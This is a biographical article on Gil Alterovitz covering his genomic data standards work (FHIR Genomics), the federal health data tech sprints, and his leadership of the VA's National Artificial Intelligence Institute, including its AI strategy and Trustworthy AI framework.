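# Gil Alterovitz: From Biomedical Informatics to Chief AI Officer in US Veterans' Health Care

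## Training and academic work on genomic data standards

Gil Alterovitz is an engineer and biomedical informatics researcher who moved from Harvard Medical School and Boston Children's Hospital into the US government. In 2017 he was a Presidential Innovation Fellow, a technologist from outside government who serves a limited term in a federal agency. In July 2019 he became the first director of artificial intelligence at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), according to Nextgov's *VA Appoints First-Ever Artificial Intelligence Director* (2019). He directed the department's National Artificial Intelligence Institute (NAII) until 2024, and by July 2023 he was also chief AI officer.

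Biomedical informatics is the study of how to store, exchange and analyse health and biological data by computer. The data range from a single patient's DNA to the health records of a whole population. According to its own description, reproduced on LittleSis, the Boston Children's programme where Alterovitz worked covers subjects including gene discovery, diagnosis, the choice of treatment and public health management.

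VA is the department that provides health care and benefits, such as disability payments, to former members of the armed forces. The Veterans Health Administration (VHA) is the part of VA that runs its hospitals and clinics. In a July 2023 presentation, Alterovitz (2023) gave his title as chief AI officer of VA. Nine months later, on the slides of *AI in Health Care at the U.S. Department of Veterans Affairs (VA)* (2024), he was chief AI officer of VHA and still director of NAII. Evan Carey became the institute's acting director that year, according to a witness biography from the U.S. Congress (2025). By then Charles Worthington held the department-wide title, and his work covered benefits processing as well as health data, as the U.S. Congress' *Charles Worthington* (2025) shows.

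### Education

Alterovitz trained as an electrical engineer. He earned a bachelor's degree in electrical and computer engineering from Carnegie Mellon University in 1998 and a master's in electrical engineering and computer science from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 2001, according to the title page of his doctoral thesis, *A Bayesian Framework for Statistical Signal Processing and Knowledge Discovery* (Alterovitz, 2006). His doctorate, in electrical and biomedical engineering, is also from MIT, through the Harvard-MIT Division of Health Sciences and Technology. The title page is dated June 2005, but MIT's library catalogue dates the degree to February 2006.

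Both theses apply signal processing to medical measurements. For his master's thesis, Alterovitz (2001) analysed readings from 46 patients under desflurane, an inhaled anaesthetic that often causes a fast heart rate at the start of an operation. He estimated and removed the noise in 31 patient variables, compressed them into five, and used those five to predict an episode of fast heart rate two minutes and twenty seconds ahead. The results suggested that this method would predict 70% of episodes with 3% false alarms.

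Alterovitz's doctoral thesis was about identifying proteins. Mass spectrometry sorts the proteins in a sample by the ratio of their mass to their electric charge and produces a chart of peaks. Using SELDI, the type of mass spectrometry he studied, researchers could find peaks that differed between sick and healthy people without knowing which proteins had made them. Purifying and identifying the protein behind one peak could take months.

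He got around this by using the relations between peaks. He built a Bayesian network from the spectra of many patients, with each peak as a node and arrows joining peaks that were statistically dependent. He then had to convert ratios into masses. The instrument measures R = M/Z, where M is the protein's mass and Z its charge, usually 1, 2 or 3, so one protein can produce several peaks. If a peak at 1294.6 depends on a peak at 3883.7, the first is probably the same protein with three charges, since 3 × 1294.6 is 3883.8. After merging such duplicates, Alterovitz looked up the remaining linked pairs in the "massome", a database he had compiled of more than 162,000 interactions between human proteins, searchable by mass. Pairs of interacting proteins with the right masses became candidates, which a laboratory could check with antibodies.

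Alterovitz tested the method on preleukemia. Biologists had taken half a year to identify two protein markers of the disease. The computation took hours to days to produce a list of candidates that included the correct pair. The thesis also makes predictions for ovarian cancer but reports no laboratory confirmation of them. One recovered pair is weak evidence that the method works generally, and Alterovitz presented it as a proof of concept. The limits he named included noisy spectra and a reliance on pairwise interactions, although proteins can also work in large complexes.

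The source databases for that project numbered the same proteins differently, so he had to convert everything to a single set of identifiers before he could merge the databases. His later work dealt with a similar problem that hospitals had with genes.

### Posts at Harvard and Boston Children's Hospital

Alterovitz first held a National Institutes of Health fellowship in biomedical informatics, according to Alibris' *Gil Alterovitz*, and then joined the faculty of Harvard Medical School, where his rank was assistant professor. He used that title on his slides, *Intelligence Augmentation at its finest* (2021), and the trade magazine Healthcare Innovation used it in *‘Sync for Genes’ to Complement ‘Sync for Science’*. Health Data Management's *Sync for Genes seeks to bring genomics to the point of care* calls him "a professor", as does VA's 2019 announcement, which Gilbert quotes in *VA appoints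 Dr. Gil Alterovitz as inaugural artificial intelligence (AI) Director*. A later official biography, GovExec's *Gil Alterovitz, PhD, FACMI, FAMIA*, calls him a "faculty member". Americans commonly call an assistant professor a professor, so these descriptions are consistent with the lower rank and are not evidence of a full professorship.

Healthcare Innovation's *VA Names First Director of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) describes Alterovitz as "formerly a professor", which is probably a mistake. VA's own announcement referred to his Harvard post in the present tense, and his slides still listed it in 2021.

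Alterovitz was a core faculty member in the Computational Health Informatics Program (formerly the Children's Hospital Informatics Program) at Boston Children's Hospital. He also directed the Biomedical Cybernetics Laboratory and was affiliated with MIT's electrical engineering department, according to Terrapinn's conference biography, *Gil Alterovitz*. By March 2021 the laboratory's address was Brigham and Women's Hospital, another Harvard teaching hospital. His federal biographies don't give start or end years for these appointments.

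### Why hospital software could not use a genetic result

In the 2010s, a doctor who ordered a genetic test usually got the results as a document. Healthcare Innovation reported in *FHIR's Key Role in Precision Medicine Initiative* that Alterovitz began one talk by showing what physicians received, a paper report with boxes checked by hand and no structured data. Alterovitz, Heale and colleagues wrote in *FHIR Genomics* (2020) that most genetic reports still entered the electronic health record as PDF files. Software meant to warn that a drug is wrong for a patient cannot reliably extract the mutation from a PDF, even though a doctor can read it there.

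Data files existed behind the documents, but they did not match. Alterovitz, Warner and colleagues described in *SMART on FHIR Genomics* (2015) how companies built their interfaces around their own storage. Illumina, which makes sequencing machines, followed the Variant Call Format, a research file that lists the places where a person's DNA differs from a reference sequence. GenoSpace and Seven Bridges Genomics had proprietary interfaces. Databases also used different naming systems for genes and mutations. A developer had to write separate code for each source or do without the data.

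Older standards helped only partly. Health Level Seven International (HL7), which writes standards for exchanging health data, had extended its version 2 messages to cover genetic reports. Critics complained that the parts of a message could lack unique identities, which made later analysis difficult. Version 3 was so rigid that a hospital had to adopt most of its model before it could send anything.

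### One variant, from laboratory to clinician

FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), HL7's newer standard, divides a health record into small units with fixed fields, called resources, such as a patient, a condition or an observation. Resources can link to one another, and a program can fetch them one at a time over the web. A profile adapts a resource to a particular use. FHIR Genomics is the part of the standard for genetic data. SMART, a separate project, lets outside apps run from within a health record. SMART on FHIR Genomics combined SMART with FHIR Genomics so that one app could use clinical and genetic data together.

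The 2015 design had three new definitions. "Sequence" held the genetic finding, "SequencingLab" recorded where it came from, and "GeneticObservation" linked it to a disease or trait. By 2020, HL7's version used a MolecularSequence resource for the raw finding and profiles of existing FHIR resources for most of the rest.

The gene KRAS in lung cancer, an example from Alterovitz's slides, illustrates how a test result is translated into FHIR. Suppose an oncologist orders a sequencing test on a tumour. The order is a FHIR resource called a ServiceRequest. The laboratory finds a T instead of the reference G at position 34 of the gene's coding sequence, a change that replaces the amino acid glycine with cysteine in the protein. The sequencing system writes this to a file in its own format, and an adaptor translates the file into FHIR. Dolin, Gothi and colleagues (2021), with Alterovitz as last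 author, built *vcf2fhir*, a utility that converts files in the Variant Call Format.

After translation, each part of the finding is stored in its own field using a shared vocabulary. The gene is recorded as a code from an international list of gene names. The change is written "c.34G>T" in Human Genome Variation Society notation. Another code marks the variant as somatic, meaning it arose in the tumour and was not inherited. MolecularSequence holds the reference sequence and the variant, an Observation holds the clinical interpretation, and a DiagnosticReport collects the results and is sent back to the hospital.

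Because the finding is kept separate from its interpretation, a laboratory can link a new Observation to the old sequence when knowledge about a mutation changes, without altering the rest. The raw data can also stay out of the health record, which would otherwise fill with material that few doctors need. Alterovitz and his co-authors proposed storing the data as hospitals store X-rays, with the large files in an archive and only their addresses in the record.

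The oncologist then opens an app from the patient's record. SMART handles the login, and the app requests the patient's variants in the same form whichever laboratory produced them. The app in the 2020 paper looks up each variant in a knowledge base from the Variant Interpretation for Cancer Consortium and displays the associated drugs. Clicking a drug shows the relevant publications, sorted by strength of evidence.

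### What the team built and tested

For the 2015 paper, outside programmers who knew nothing of SMART or FHIR beforehand used the specification to write apps. Some were undergraduates at universities in China and others were professionals at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. Of the three apps the paper presents, one combined clinical, genetic and sensor data on diabetes, another estimated disease risk from inherited variants, and a third compared a cancer patient with others who had similar clinical features and mutations. The team also made prototype adaptors for data from Illumina, from the consumer testing company 23andMe and from a Vanderbilt research database.

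This feasibility test succeeded, but it did not measure how often translation introduced errors or whether any patient's treatment changed. Alterovitz and colleagues did not say how long the developers took, only that they finished "within a short timeframe". The 2020 app likewise ran on sample patient data in a test environment. The authors added that hospitals, universities and vendors in several countries had experimented with the standard.

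HL7's Clinical Genomics Work Group voted to include parts of the 2015 design in a profile for the next FHIR draft. Alterovitz was a co-chair of the group, and the paper discloses that two of its authors were co-chairs. This makes the vote weaker evidence of outside approval, although the profile still had to pass a wider HL7 ballot.

Sync for Genes took the standard to organisations that produce and use genetic data. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health IT, the federal office that promotes electronic health records, backed the project, and Alterovitz led it. It complemented Sync for Science, which let people send their own health records to researchers. The first-phase report, Alterovitz, Brown and colleagues' *Sync for Genes* (2017), has co-authors from Illumina, the Food and Drug Administration, a bone marrow programme, and the testing companies Counsyl and Foundation Medicine.

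### Other work and advisory roles

Alterovitz was also principal investigator of TBResist, a tuberculosis project, and a member of a federal advisory task force on precision medicine, which tailors treatment to a patient's genes and circumstances. Presidential Innovation Fellows' *Gil Alterovitz* lists both roles without dates or results. GovExec's 2019 biography, *Gil Alterovitz, PhD, FACMI*, also lists him as a core author of that year's national plan for AI research and development. By 2023, FedScoop's *Dr. Gil Alterovitz* credited him with more than 80 peer-reviewed publications and three books, including *Systems Bioinformatics* and *Automation in Proteomics and Genomics*, which both teach biology to engineers through cases.

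### FHIR Genomics in 2025 and 2026

In its early years, the standard was used to report single variants. It now also covers large structural changes in DNA, the gene versions that affect drug response and the tissue types that matter for transplants, according to *Assessment of the adequacy of the Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR) Genomics*, a study from March 2026. Developers still revise the standard through ballots and through test events held three times a year. The 2026 study aimed to check whether it can adequately represent reports on tumour tests, the use illustrated by the KRAS example.

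Some ambiguity remains even with shared fields. Laboratories can describe one variant in several valid ways, for instance because its coordinates differ between versions of the reference genome, so software has to convert these descriptions to a common form before comparing them. Dolin, Todor and colleagues published a reference implementation for that task in *Genetic data normalization for genomic medicine* (2025). Alterovitz was not an author, but five of the paper's ten authors were his co-authors on the 2021 conversion utility.

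## The government fellowship and the health data sprints

The Presidential Innovation Fellowship brought Alterovitz into government. The White House science office created the programme in 2012, and the General Services Administration (GSA), which provides shared services to other agencies, has housed it since 2013. By 2019 it had recruited 135 fellows to work in 35 agencies, according to Presidential Innovation Fellows' *Artificial Intelligence and Open Data Innovation for Health* (2019), a case study Alterovitz co-wrote.

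Sources place Alterovitz in different agencies during the fellowship. *Harnessing Open Data and AI for Health*, from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), lists him at GSA, while Nextgov/FCW's *Federal 100* (2019) lists him at VA. iHeart's *VA Taps Its Inaugural AI Director* describes him as a fellow with HHS. Most likely, GSA ran the fellowship, Alterovitz worked with VA on its data, and HHS was his partner on one large project. HHS did not count him as staff; its blog gave his post as research affiliate at VA. The dates are also approximate. PIFF's *PIFs Launch Program to Turn Health Data Into Helpful Digital Tools* (2018) calls him a 2017 fellow, and he still had the title in March 2019.

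### Matching cancer patients to clinical trials

The project with HHS, the Health Tech Sprint (also known as TOP Health), started on 15 October 2018 and ran for 14 weeks. It followed the model of The Opportunity Project, a Census Bureau programme in which outside teams build digital tools from open federal data. Kristen Honey, HHS's innovator in residence, co-led the sprint and ran its Lyme disease track, which produced an app for reporting ticks, among other products. Alterovitz ran the other track, the "AI-able data ecosystem" pilot. He used "AI-able" to describe data that an agency designs from the start for training and testing AI.

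The pilot aimed to help patients with serious diseases, mainly cancer, find clinical trials of new treatments. In the official account, *Deep Dive* (2019), Gisele Sarosy, an oncologist at the National Cancer Institute, explained that searches often returned trials the patient could not join and missed relevant ones, especially trials that recruit by mutation rather than by the organ where the cancer began. The eligibility criteria were long and inconsistent, and did not put the most important conditions first. As with the genetic reports in PDF files, software could not use the text reliably.

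The National Cancer Institute therefore made three datasets for the sprint. One contained eligibility criteria translated into machine-readable code. Another held 100 patient records based on calls to the institute's information service and supplemented with synthetic data. For the third, oncology professionals compared 30 patient records with 50 trials and marked whether each element of a record met the corresponding criterion. Their judgements served as an answer key for the AI tools.

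Seventeen agencies took part. VA gave access to de-identified records of cancer patients, and the patent office released a list of invention topics that no single patent had yet combined. A physician from the Food and Drug Administration and a health professional from the Defense Department each spent a fifth of their time preparing data.

The outside teams came from Flatiron Health, Microsoft Healthcare, Oracle, Philips Research, TrialX, Rush University's medical centre and the Department of Energy's Oak Ridge National Laboratory. *“TOP Health” Tech Sprint Unleashes the Power of Open Data and AI* (Honey and Alterovitz, 2019) described what each had made. Philips turned trial criteria into a form that software could compare with patient data. Microsoft built a chatbot that helped patients and doctors search for trials. Oak Ridge began a knowledge graph, a network of linked concepts drawn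 from trial documents. The Rush team built a search tool and spun it out as a company.

The teams presented their results online on 16 January 2019. FedScoop reported that a government shutdown had left the Census Bureau without funding, which delayed the public demonstration. The teams showed their tools to officials at the White House complex on 28 February and to the public the next day.

Flatiron, which gave the most specific account of what happened next, had built a matching engine on the institute's mock data and then switched to real patient records. In *Bringing OncoTrials to the TOP* (2019), the company said it would release the engine the following month to more than 50 cancer practices, which were treating over 300,000 patients. TrialX planned to add its work to its existing recruitment platform, and Philips planned installations at customer sites during 2019. All three companies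 were announcing plans and had products to sell. These plans are evidence that the sprint influenced commercial software, but not that more patients joined trials.

People who had worked with the teams were also cautious. Sarosy considered some of the tools "still quite early in development". Rick Bangs, a cancer survivor and patient advocate, found the demonstrations promising but doubted that any one supplier could solve the problem alone. He added that matching had to account for where a patient lives.

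### Data as a two-way link

Alterovitz's central idea was that agencies and AI developers should each get something from a data release. His *Incentivizing an AI-able Data Ecosystem Between Federal and Non-Federal Entities* compared the usual practice to a radio broadcast, in which an agency publishes what it has and hears little back. He wanted something closer to a group call. The agency would release a dataset, developers would report what they could not use, and the agency would fix the data and release it again. In return, developers would show the agency how well their tools worked.

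He illustrated the agency's side with the problem of choosing between two products. Suppose one company claims its trial-matching tool is 99% accurate and another claims 90%. The 99% tool may be worse, because it may have learned the quirks of its training data and fail on other trials. The agency can compare the two only by testing both on the same data, which neither was trained on. So the sprint's organisers released part of the data for training and kept part back for testing. Alterovitz called this role the "honest broker" and suggested that agencies or independent third parties could take it on later.

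He also devised two sets of award levels. "Data's Choice" rated how useful an agency's data was to developers, and "AI's Choice" rated how far an agency could trust a developer's tool. Each level required the ones below it.

| Level | Data's Choice (agency's data) | AI's Choice (developer's tool) |
|---|---|---|
| Bronze | Software can read the format | The tool uses the sprint's datasets |
| Silver | Documentation covers the data's origin and quality | The developer fixes the model, then shares its predictions on unseen test data |
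| Gold | The agency revises and re-releases the data after feedback | An outside party uses and evaluates the tool |
| Diamond | The agency designs the data for AI and withholds a test set | The developer gives something back, such as code or data |

No level of the framework required a minimum score, because Alterovitz did not want the companies to compete openly with one another. Microsoft, Flatiron, Philips, Oracle, TrialX and Rush all reached diamond, so the awards gave an agency no reason to buy from one rather than another. The official account contains no accuracy figures to support its claim that AI could make trial searches more precise. With only 30 patients in the answer key, even a high score would have been weak evidence.

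The feedback on data has better support. The TOP Health site offers a second version of the clinicians' matches, and Sarosy said talking to developers had helped her think of ways to refine the institute's datasets. The paper also lists barriers the teams met. For example, experts had trouble turning written criteria into logical statements, and technical terms that suited AI confused patients.

### The 2019 national AI plan

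In March 2019 Alterovitz presented the sprint to the federal working group on AI research. Some of its members were updating the National AI Research and Development Strategic Plan at the time. A GovExec biography lists him as a core author of the plan but does not specify which parts he wrote.

The plan appeared that June. Its fifth strategy, to develop shared public datasets and environments for training and testing AI, closely matches his argument. But that strategy was already in the 2016 edition, so he cannot have originated it. The 2019 edition added a strategy on public-private partnerships, which, according to the case study, cites the Health Tech Sprint. Because Alterovitz was an author of the plan, the citation is weak evidence that others valued the sprint. He received outside recognition in 2019 with a Fed100 award, a trade-press honour for work in federal technology.

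### The method moves to VA

In July 2019 VA and the fellowship programme launched a sprint of VA's own. In *Collaborative AI Research and Development in Government*, Alterovitz (2019) explained how it would change the order of steps in a partnership. Normally a company signs a research agreement before it sees any data, which he compared in his slides to a blind date and marriage. In a sprint, the company first receives a small dataset in the same format as the real one and has about 90 days to build a tool. VA and the company then decide whether to sign an agreement for the full data, and if they do, the tool is ready to run on it. Flatiron had already worked this way when it moved from mock records to real ones.

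NAII took over the AI Tech Sprints, and they became competitions with prize money. The 2020–21 round focused on ways to help veterans whom VA was not then serving. More than 61 teams signed up, five times as many as for the previous sprint, according to the VA Office of Research & Development. VA counted 44 that took part. Behavidence won $50,000 for a phone app that groups users by behaviour and flags those at higher risk of suicide. SoKat Consulting won $25,000 for a chatbot that answers questions using a veteran's medical records. General Dynamics IT won $10,000 for software that classifies skin lesions and helps staff check whether a photograph is good enough for a cancer diagnosis. Three other teams received $5,000 each.

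These were prototypes. VA offered further evaluation and possible pilots but reported no deployment in its announcement. The goal of a later sprint was another prototype, a platform to test federal employees' knowledge of AI and recommend courses.

Alterovitz's slides for *Leveraging Cloud Computing for AI R&D* include a February 2021 news report that students in Northern Virginia had launched an app to connect veterans and others with clinical trials, including COVID-19 trials. He does not say in the slides whether the app came from a sprint.

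### The sprint on health worker burnout

The largest sprint began on 31 October 2023, the day after President Biden signed an executive order on AI that required VA to hold two such competitions. VA ran them as two tracks with $1 million in prizes. The aim was to reduce burnout among doctors and nurses by cutting their paperwork.

The first track was for "ambient dictation", software that listens to an appointment and drafts the clinical note. The second dealt with records from outside VA. When a veteran sees a private doctor at VA's expense, the records often come back as long PDF files. Teams had to extract the important facts into a structured form that VA clinicians could use.

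VA received more than 200 applications and picked 100 teams using set criteria. Sixty advanced to a test of their software's output, and in March 2024 VA named 25 finalists, 15 in the dictation track and 10 in the outside records track. The finalists ranged from start-ups to Palantir and Booz Allen Hamilton. Fox reports in *VA awards Abridge and Nuance AI contract to help reduce burnout* that each track offered $300,000 for first place, $150,000 for second and $50,000 for third.

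VA held the award ceremony on 21 May 2024. Reports differ on how many winners there were. GovCIO Media & Research's *VA Tech Sprints Eye AI to Tackle Clinician Burnout* counts ten across the tracks, while Fox calls all 15 dictation finalists winners. Microsoft's *DAX Copilot—AI-powered solution wins AI Tech Sprint to reduce clinician burnout* (2024) reports that judges chose its product, made by its subsidiary Nuance, as the best in the dictation track. FedScoop's *VA plans to award AI tech sprint winners contracts* names both Nuance and a start-up, Abridge, as winners in that track. Neither Fox nor GovCIO names the winners for outside records.

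Carolyn Clancy, a senior VA health official, said VA and a company could use the same words in an AI contract and mean different things. Another benefit of the sprint, she said, was that watching the software work brought them closer to a shared meaning.

### From prize to routine use

Shereef Elnahal, who then headed VHA, expected the pilots to take "an order of months, certainly not years". In July 2024 VA announced that it intended to give Abridge and Nuance contracts without further competition. It did not sign its $5,369,500 contract with Abridge until 23 June 2025 (SAM Daily, 2025). Nuance did not get a final contract. Knowtex, another finalist, replaced it, according to Fierce Healthcare's *VA plans to roll out Abridge and Knowtex AI tech*.

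The pilots began at about ten medical centres in late 2025, roughly a year and a half after the award ceremony. Orlando VA Health Care System (2026) introduced the software for selected appointments in January, and VA's Providence centre followed in primary care in March. Oliverio (2026) reported in *VA inventory report reveals 367 AI systems operating in healthcare* that by June, VA's public list of its AI uses included the scribe as a tool for medical appointments. Pennic (2026) reported in *Abridge Wins Seat on $775.7M VA Enterprise Contract* that by September, Abridge was operating in more than 75 of VA's 170 medical centres.

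Abridge's scribe is therefore a sprint winner in routine use, but the sprint did not create it. VA's contract notice describes it as a commercial off-the-shelf product, and hundreds of healthcare organisations were already using Nuance's rival software when it won. In the Health Tech Sprint, companies had built new features with the help of new government data. The burnout sprint mainly helped VA choose among existing products, although Alterovitz still described data as a "bidirectional link" in his April 2024 slides about that sprint.

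Evidence that the scribe reduces burnout is much weaker than evidence that clinicians use it. In *How the country's largest health system is scaling ambient AI at speed* (2026), a sponsored Becker's article, an Abridge manager said the software was about to record its 400,000th VA visit in late June. At the Memphis centre, 55% of primary care clinicians were using it. A national VA team audits a sample of notes, and the manager said Abridge always ranked first for quality. The article gives no audit scores and no measurements of hours saved or burnout.

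In September 2026, VA nevertheless planned to expand the technology gradually through a department-wide contract (Robles, 2026, *VA to gradually expand medical AI scribe following successful pilots*). Abridge won a place on the contract through a distribution partner. VA facilities can order up to $775.72 million from all the vendors combined over five years, so Abridge's share depends on how many facilities choose its software.

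## Founding the National Artificial Intelligence Institute at Veterans Affairs

VA announced Alterovitz's appointment as its first director of AI on 10 July 2019. His post was in the Office of Research and Development, which runs VA's medical research. According to Nextgov, he had already begun connecting the department with AI experts in universities and industry and taking stock of the AI projects that various parts of VA had started.

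Alterovitz's main reason for the work was VA's data. The department held records on more than 9 million veterans, and he said AI was "key to really taking advantage of that data". He also called AI "really the only way to move forward" on lowering costs and improving care.

The genetic records were especially valuable. By 2020 VA's Million Veteran Program had genetic data from about 800,000 donated blood samples, as Defense Media Network reported, and researchers could link the data to medical records. VA called the collection the largest of its kind in the world. Alterovitz had worked on a related problem at Harvard, which was how to get genetic results into health records.

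The data also had limits. At a House Committee on Veterans' Affairs hearing in January 2024, Charles Worthington, then VA's chief AI officer, said that the veteran population differs from the general population in gender and other respects (*The Future of Data Privacy and Artificial Intelligence at VA*, 2025). Researchers who build a model from VA data alone have to allow for that.

### How the institute began

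Healthcare Innovation's *VA Launches National Artificial Intelligence Institute* (2019) reported the launch of NAII on 6 December 2019, five months after Alterovitz's appointment. The Department of Veterans Affairs linked the founding to National Veterans and Military Families Month (November). GovCIO's date of June 2019, before VA had an AI director, is probably a mistake.

Two parts of VA set up NAII together: the Office of Research and Development, where Alterovitz worked, and the Center for Strategic Partnerships, which belonged to the Secretary's office. In FedHealthIT's March 2020 interview, *A Look at the new National Artificial Intelligence Institute (NAII)*, Alterovitz explained why VA wanted such an institute. Outside companies had the AI skills but struggled to get health data. With its own AI experts, VA could choose smaller sets of data to share, as it did in the AI Tech Sprints,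 and keep the rest private. The Virginia students' clinical trial app won an honourable mention in the first of those sprints.

The institute's stated mission was to make VA "the preeminent organization" for AI research, development and training, with influence worldwide. Its research had five areas:

- Deep learning, in which layered neural networks learn a task from examples. Alterovitz thought it suited VA's large and messy records, such as clinical notes with typing errors.
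- Trustworthy AI, which follows the country's laws and values. One requirement is that the training data represent the people the tool will serve.
- Privacy-preserving AI, including methods that let a program calculate with encrypted health data without decrypting it.
- Explainable AI, which shows a doctor how a system reached its recommendation.
- Multiscale analysis, which combines evidence of different sizes or time spans, from molecules to whole organs or from one blood test to years of records.

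VA was using AI before the institute existed. One programme, REACH VET, scanned medical records for signs of suicide risk. FedScoop reported that the institute would work on such existing projects as well as new ones. Other AI reached VA hospitals without the institute's help. Worthington told the House subcommittee that much of it came inside medical devices, such as GI Genius, which helps doctors look for cancer.

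Alterovitz led the institute from the start, and his part in running it and setting up VA's AI Task Force is well documented. It is less clear whether founding the institute was his own idea. VA's announcement names him as director but does not mention who proposed the institute. In interviews he said that "we" wanted to build expertise within VA and that "we established an AI Task Force" to bring VA's offices together.

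### Staff and medical centres

NAII placed people with AI experience in medical centres and offices around the country, according to the VA Office of Research & Development. Neither that office's 2022 page on the institute nor VA's announcement gives a budget or headcount. A 2023 paper on research ethics gives a rough idea of the institute's size, since six of its nine authors, including Alterovitz, listed NAII as their affiliation.

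Some members of the network also held hospital posts. Andrew Borkowski, a pathologist at the VA hospital in Tampa, listed the institute as one of his affiliations in 2024. In 2020 he and a colleague were training software to tell cancerous cells from healthy ones in images of tissue slides. In early studies the software was more than 95% accurate.

In *Precision Oncology in Veterans Affairs Medical Centers*, Alterovitz (2023) summarised the network's method as "Pilot, Iterate, Scale", meaning that staff would try a tool at a few centres, improve it and then spread it to others. He also listed diversity of patients as an aim. A tool that works in one hospital may fail in another with different patients, and testing across a network can reveal this before the tool spreads.

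The institute's first prominent project was a model that predicted which COVID-19 patients would die. Alterovitz and three co-authors built it from the medical histories, test results and other details of more than 10,000 veterans treated between March and August 2020. According to their summary on the VA Office of Research & Development's newsroom page, the best version gave a patient who died a higher risk than one who survived in 87% of randomly chosen pairs. Its other score, 0.41, is roughly the share of patients flagged as likely to die who did die, averaged across different cut-offs for flagging. The model was good at ranking patients, but many of those it flagged would survive.

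The Washington DC VA Medical Center piloted a dashboard that showed doctors each patient's risk score and the factors behind it. One doctor expected the model to overstate the danger to a recovering patient with a kidney disorder, but it gave a fairly low risk of 0.31. This is only one case, and the published scores measure how well the model predicts, not whether the dashboard improved care. Alterovitz told the subcommittee that the institute was collaborating on 15 to 20 projects by January 2024.

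### The 2021 strategy

The institute compared the plans of other departments as a basis for VA's AI strategy. In *Artificial Intelligence Strategies and Synergy in the Federal Space*, Ciesielski and Alterovitz found that five of the 15 executive departments had an explicit AI strategy: VA, Defense, Justice, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services. They warned that separate strategies within one department lead to conflicting standards, wasted money and needless competition.

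VA risked this because its offices were developing AI separately. The AI Task Force brought them together, and Alterovitz stressed that it included offices outside research. VA reviewed its existing AI work and held sessions to agree on goals. More than 20 offices took part.

The Department of Veterans Affairs' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Strategy* (2021) is dated July of that year, and VA put it into effect in late September. It has four goals:

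1. Use existing AI to improve results for veterans.
2. Increase VA's own capacity in AI.
3. Increase the trust of veterans and others in AI.
4. Build on partnerships with other agencies and industry.

Sources differ on who gets credit for the strategy. The strategy lists the task force as its author, the research office's page credits NAII with leading the work, and a FedScoop profile credits Alterovitz with bringing the offices together. These accounts are compatible if he coordinated the work and many people wrote the text. VA called itself one of the first five federal agencies with an official AI strategy. That claim is probably based on the count in Alterovitz's own paper, which compared only the executive departments and left out independent agencies.

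The strategy lists measures of progress, such as the share of VA leaders with training in AI management and the share of AI tools that earn a "trustworthy AI" certificate, but sets no targets for them. Under the strategy, VA was to decide which AI pilots needed approval from an ethics board, a privacy office or an outside regulator. It was also to create a certification procedure to ensure that developers trained their tools on data representative of the people VA serves. In VA's announcement, Alterovitz spoke of "a balance between innovation, safety and trust" and promised training for leaders, practitioners and users.

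### The Trustworthy AI framework

In December 2020 President Trump signed Executive Order 13960, which set nine principles for federal agencies' use of AI but left the agencies to work out most of the detailed standards. Alterovitz told GovCIO, in *AI is Driving Accessibility, Equity in VA Health Care*, that his team had written a paper on how the principles could apply "in VA settings". He was probably referring to *Ethical Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, which starts from older rules for research on people and argues that some groups of veterans need extra protection.

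By July 2022, the institute had turned the principles into a checklist for AI projects. Alterovitz said the checklist drew on VA surveys of AI experts, MeriTalk reported. At the same event, he said VA was "developing and piloting" a framework for trustworthy AI, according to Gilbert's *How Emerging Tech is Improving Veteran Health Care, Access*.

VA adopted the framework in July 2023 with six principles. Isaacks and Borkowski explain them in *Implementing Trustworthy AI in VA High Reliability Health Care Organizations* (2024):

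| Principle | What VA promised to do |
|---|---|
| Purposeful | Use AI for a real need of patients or staff, and avoid piling on extra features |
| Effective and safe | Test the tool on representative data and watch for unintended harm |
| Secure and private | Prevent unauthorised access and audit how staff use the system |
| Fair and equitable | Look for bias by race, gender or age, and correct it |
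| Transparent and explainable | Document the tool's data, testing and limits, and teach staff and patients to interpret its results |
| Accountable and monitored | Look for falling reliability after launch and retrain the model when needed |

Isaacks and Borkowski credit Joshua Mueller, Theo Tiffney, John Zachary and Alterovitz with creating the principles. Their article describes what VA intended to do and gives no results.

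Alterovitz (2023) presented the framework that July and said it combined Order 13960 with other documents, including two executive orders on racial equity, VA's own data ethics framework and the White House's AI Bill of Rights, a set of non-binding principles from 2022. He later told the House subcommittee that it also drew on guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for technical standards. With the framework, a project team could work from one list instead of half a dozen documents.

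To apply the framework, VA first catalogued its uses of AI. Reviewers then went through a series of questions about each use and classed it as consistent or inconsistent with the principles. Because the principles combined the various orders, a use consistent with them also counted as consistent with the orders. Alterovitz said in January 2024 that the institute had done this for "a couple years", so the reviews began before the framework was final. He planned to update the process for President Biden's October 2023 order on AI.

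The two classes made it simple for VA to sort a long list, but they did not show how serious a problem was. A tool with incomplete documentation and a tool that harmed one group of patients could both be classed as inconsistent. When the subcommittee's chairman asked Alterovitz how he recognised a bad use of AI, he described the questions in general terms and gave no example of a use that had failed.

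### One hospital tool under review

In a hypothetical case, a VA hospital wants software that warns nurses when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A company trained the software on patients at a civilian hospital, who were younger than VA's patients and included more women.

The hospital's doctors first want to test the tool in a study. Research on human subjects needs approval from an institutional review board (IRB), a committee that checks whether participants give informed consent, the benefits justify the risks, and no group unfairly bears the burden of the research. Congress required such boards in 1974, after the Tuskegee study, in which government researchers had left Black men with syphilis untreated.

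IRB members often know little about AI. In *Informing the ethical review of human subjects research utilizing artificial intelligence*, Makridis, Boese and colleagues (2023) therefore wrote extra questions for researchers to answer in their applications. The questions cover the AI system and its use of data, and are meant to give board members the information they need without requiring technical expertise. Alterovitz was the paper's last author.

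The main worry in the sepsis study is the training data. A tool can be better than current practice on average and still be worse for one group, such as elderly men. Because the software runs automatically on every patient, the same error could affect many people before anyone noticed. The board can discuss the problem with the researchers, ask for changes or refuse the study. Makridis and colleagues described the questions as a way to start that discussion, not as fixed rules.

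If the board approves the study, the patients receive a model card, a short document that explains what an AI tool does and how it is used. Alterovitz's April 2024 slides describe it as part of the informed consent process for patients and as information for staff. The sepsis card might explain that the software estimates risk from blood tests and vital signs, that a doctor makes the decision, and that the company developed the tool with younger patients. A nurse who knows about the age difference has a reason not to rely on the absence of an alert when an elderly patient looks ill.

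If the study goes well and the hospital decides to buy the software for routine use, the purchase does not need the IRB's approval because it is not research. Hospitals can also introduce AI through quality improvement projects, which aim to improve care but are not formal research. Makridis and colleagues acknowledged that their questions did not yet cover such routes.

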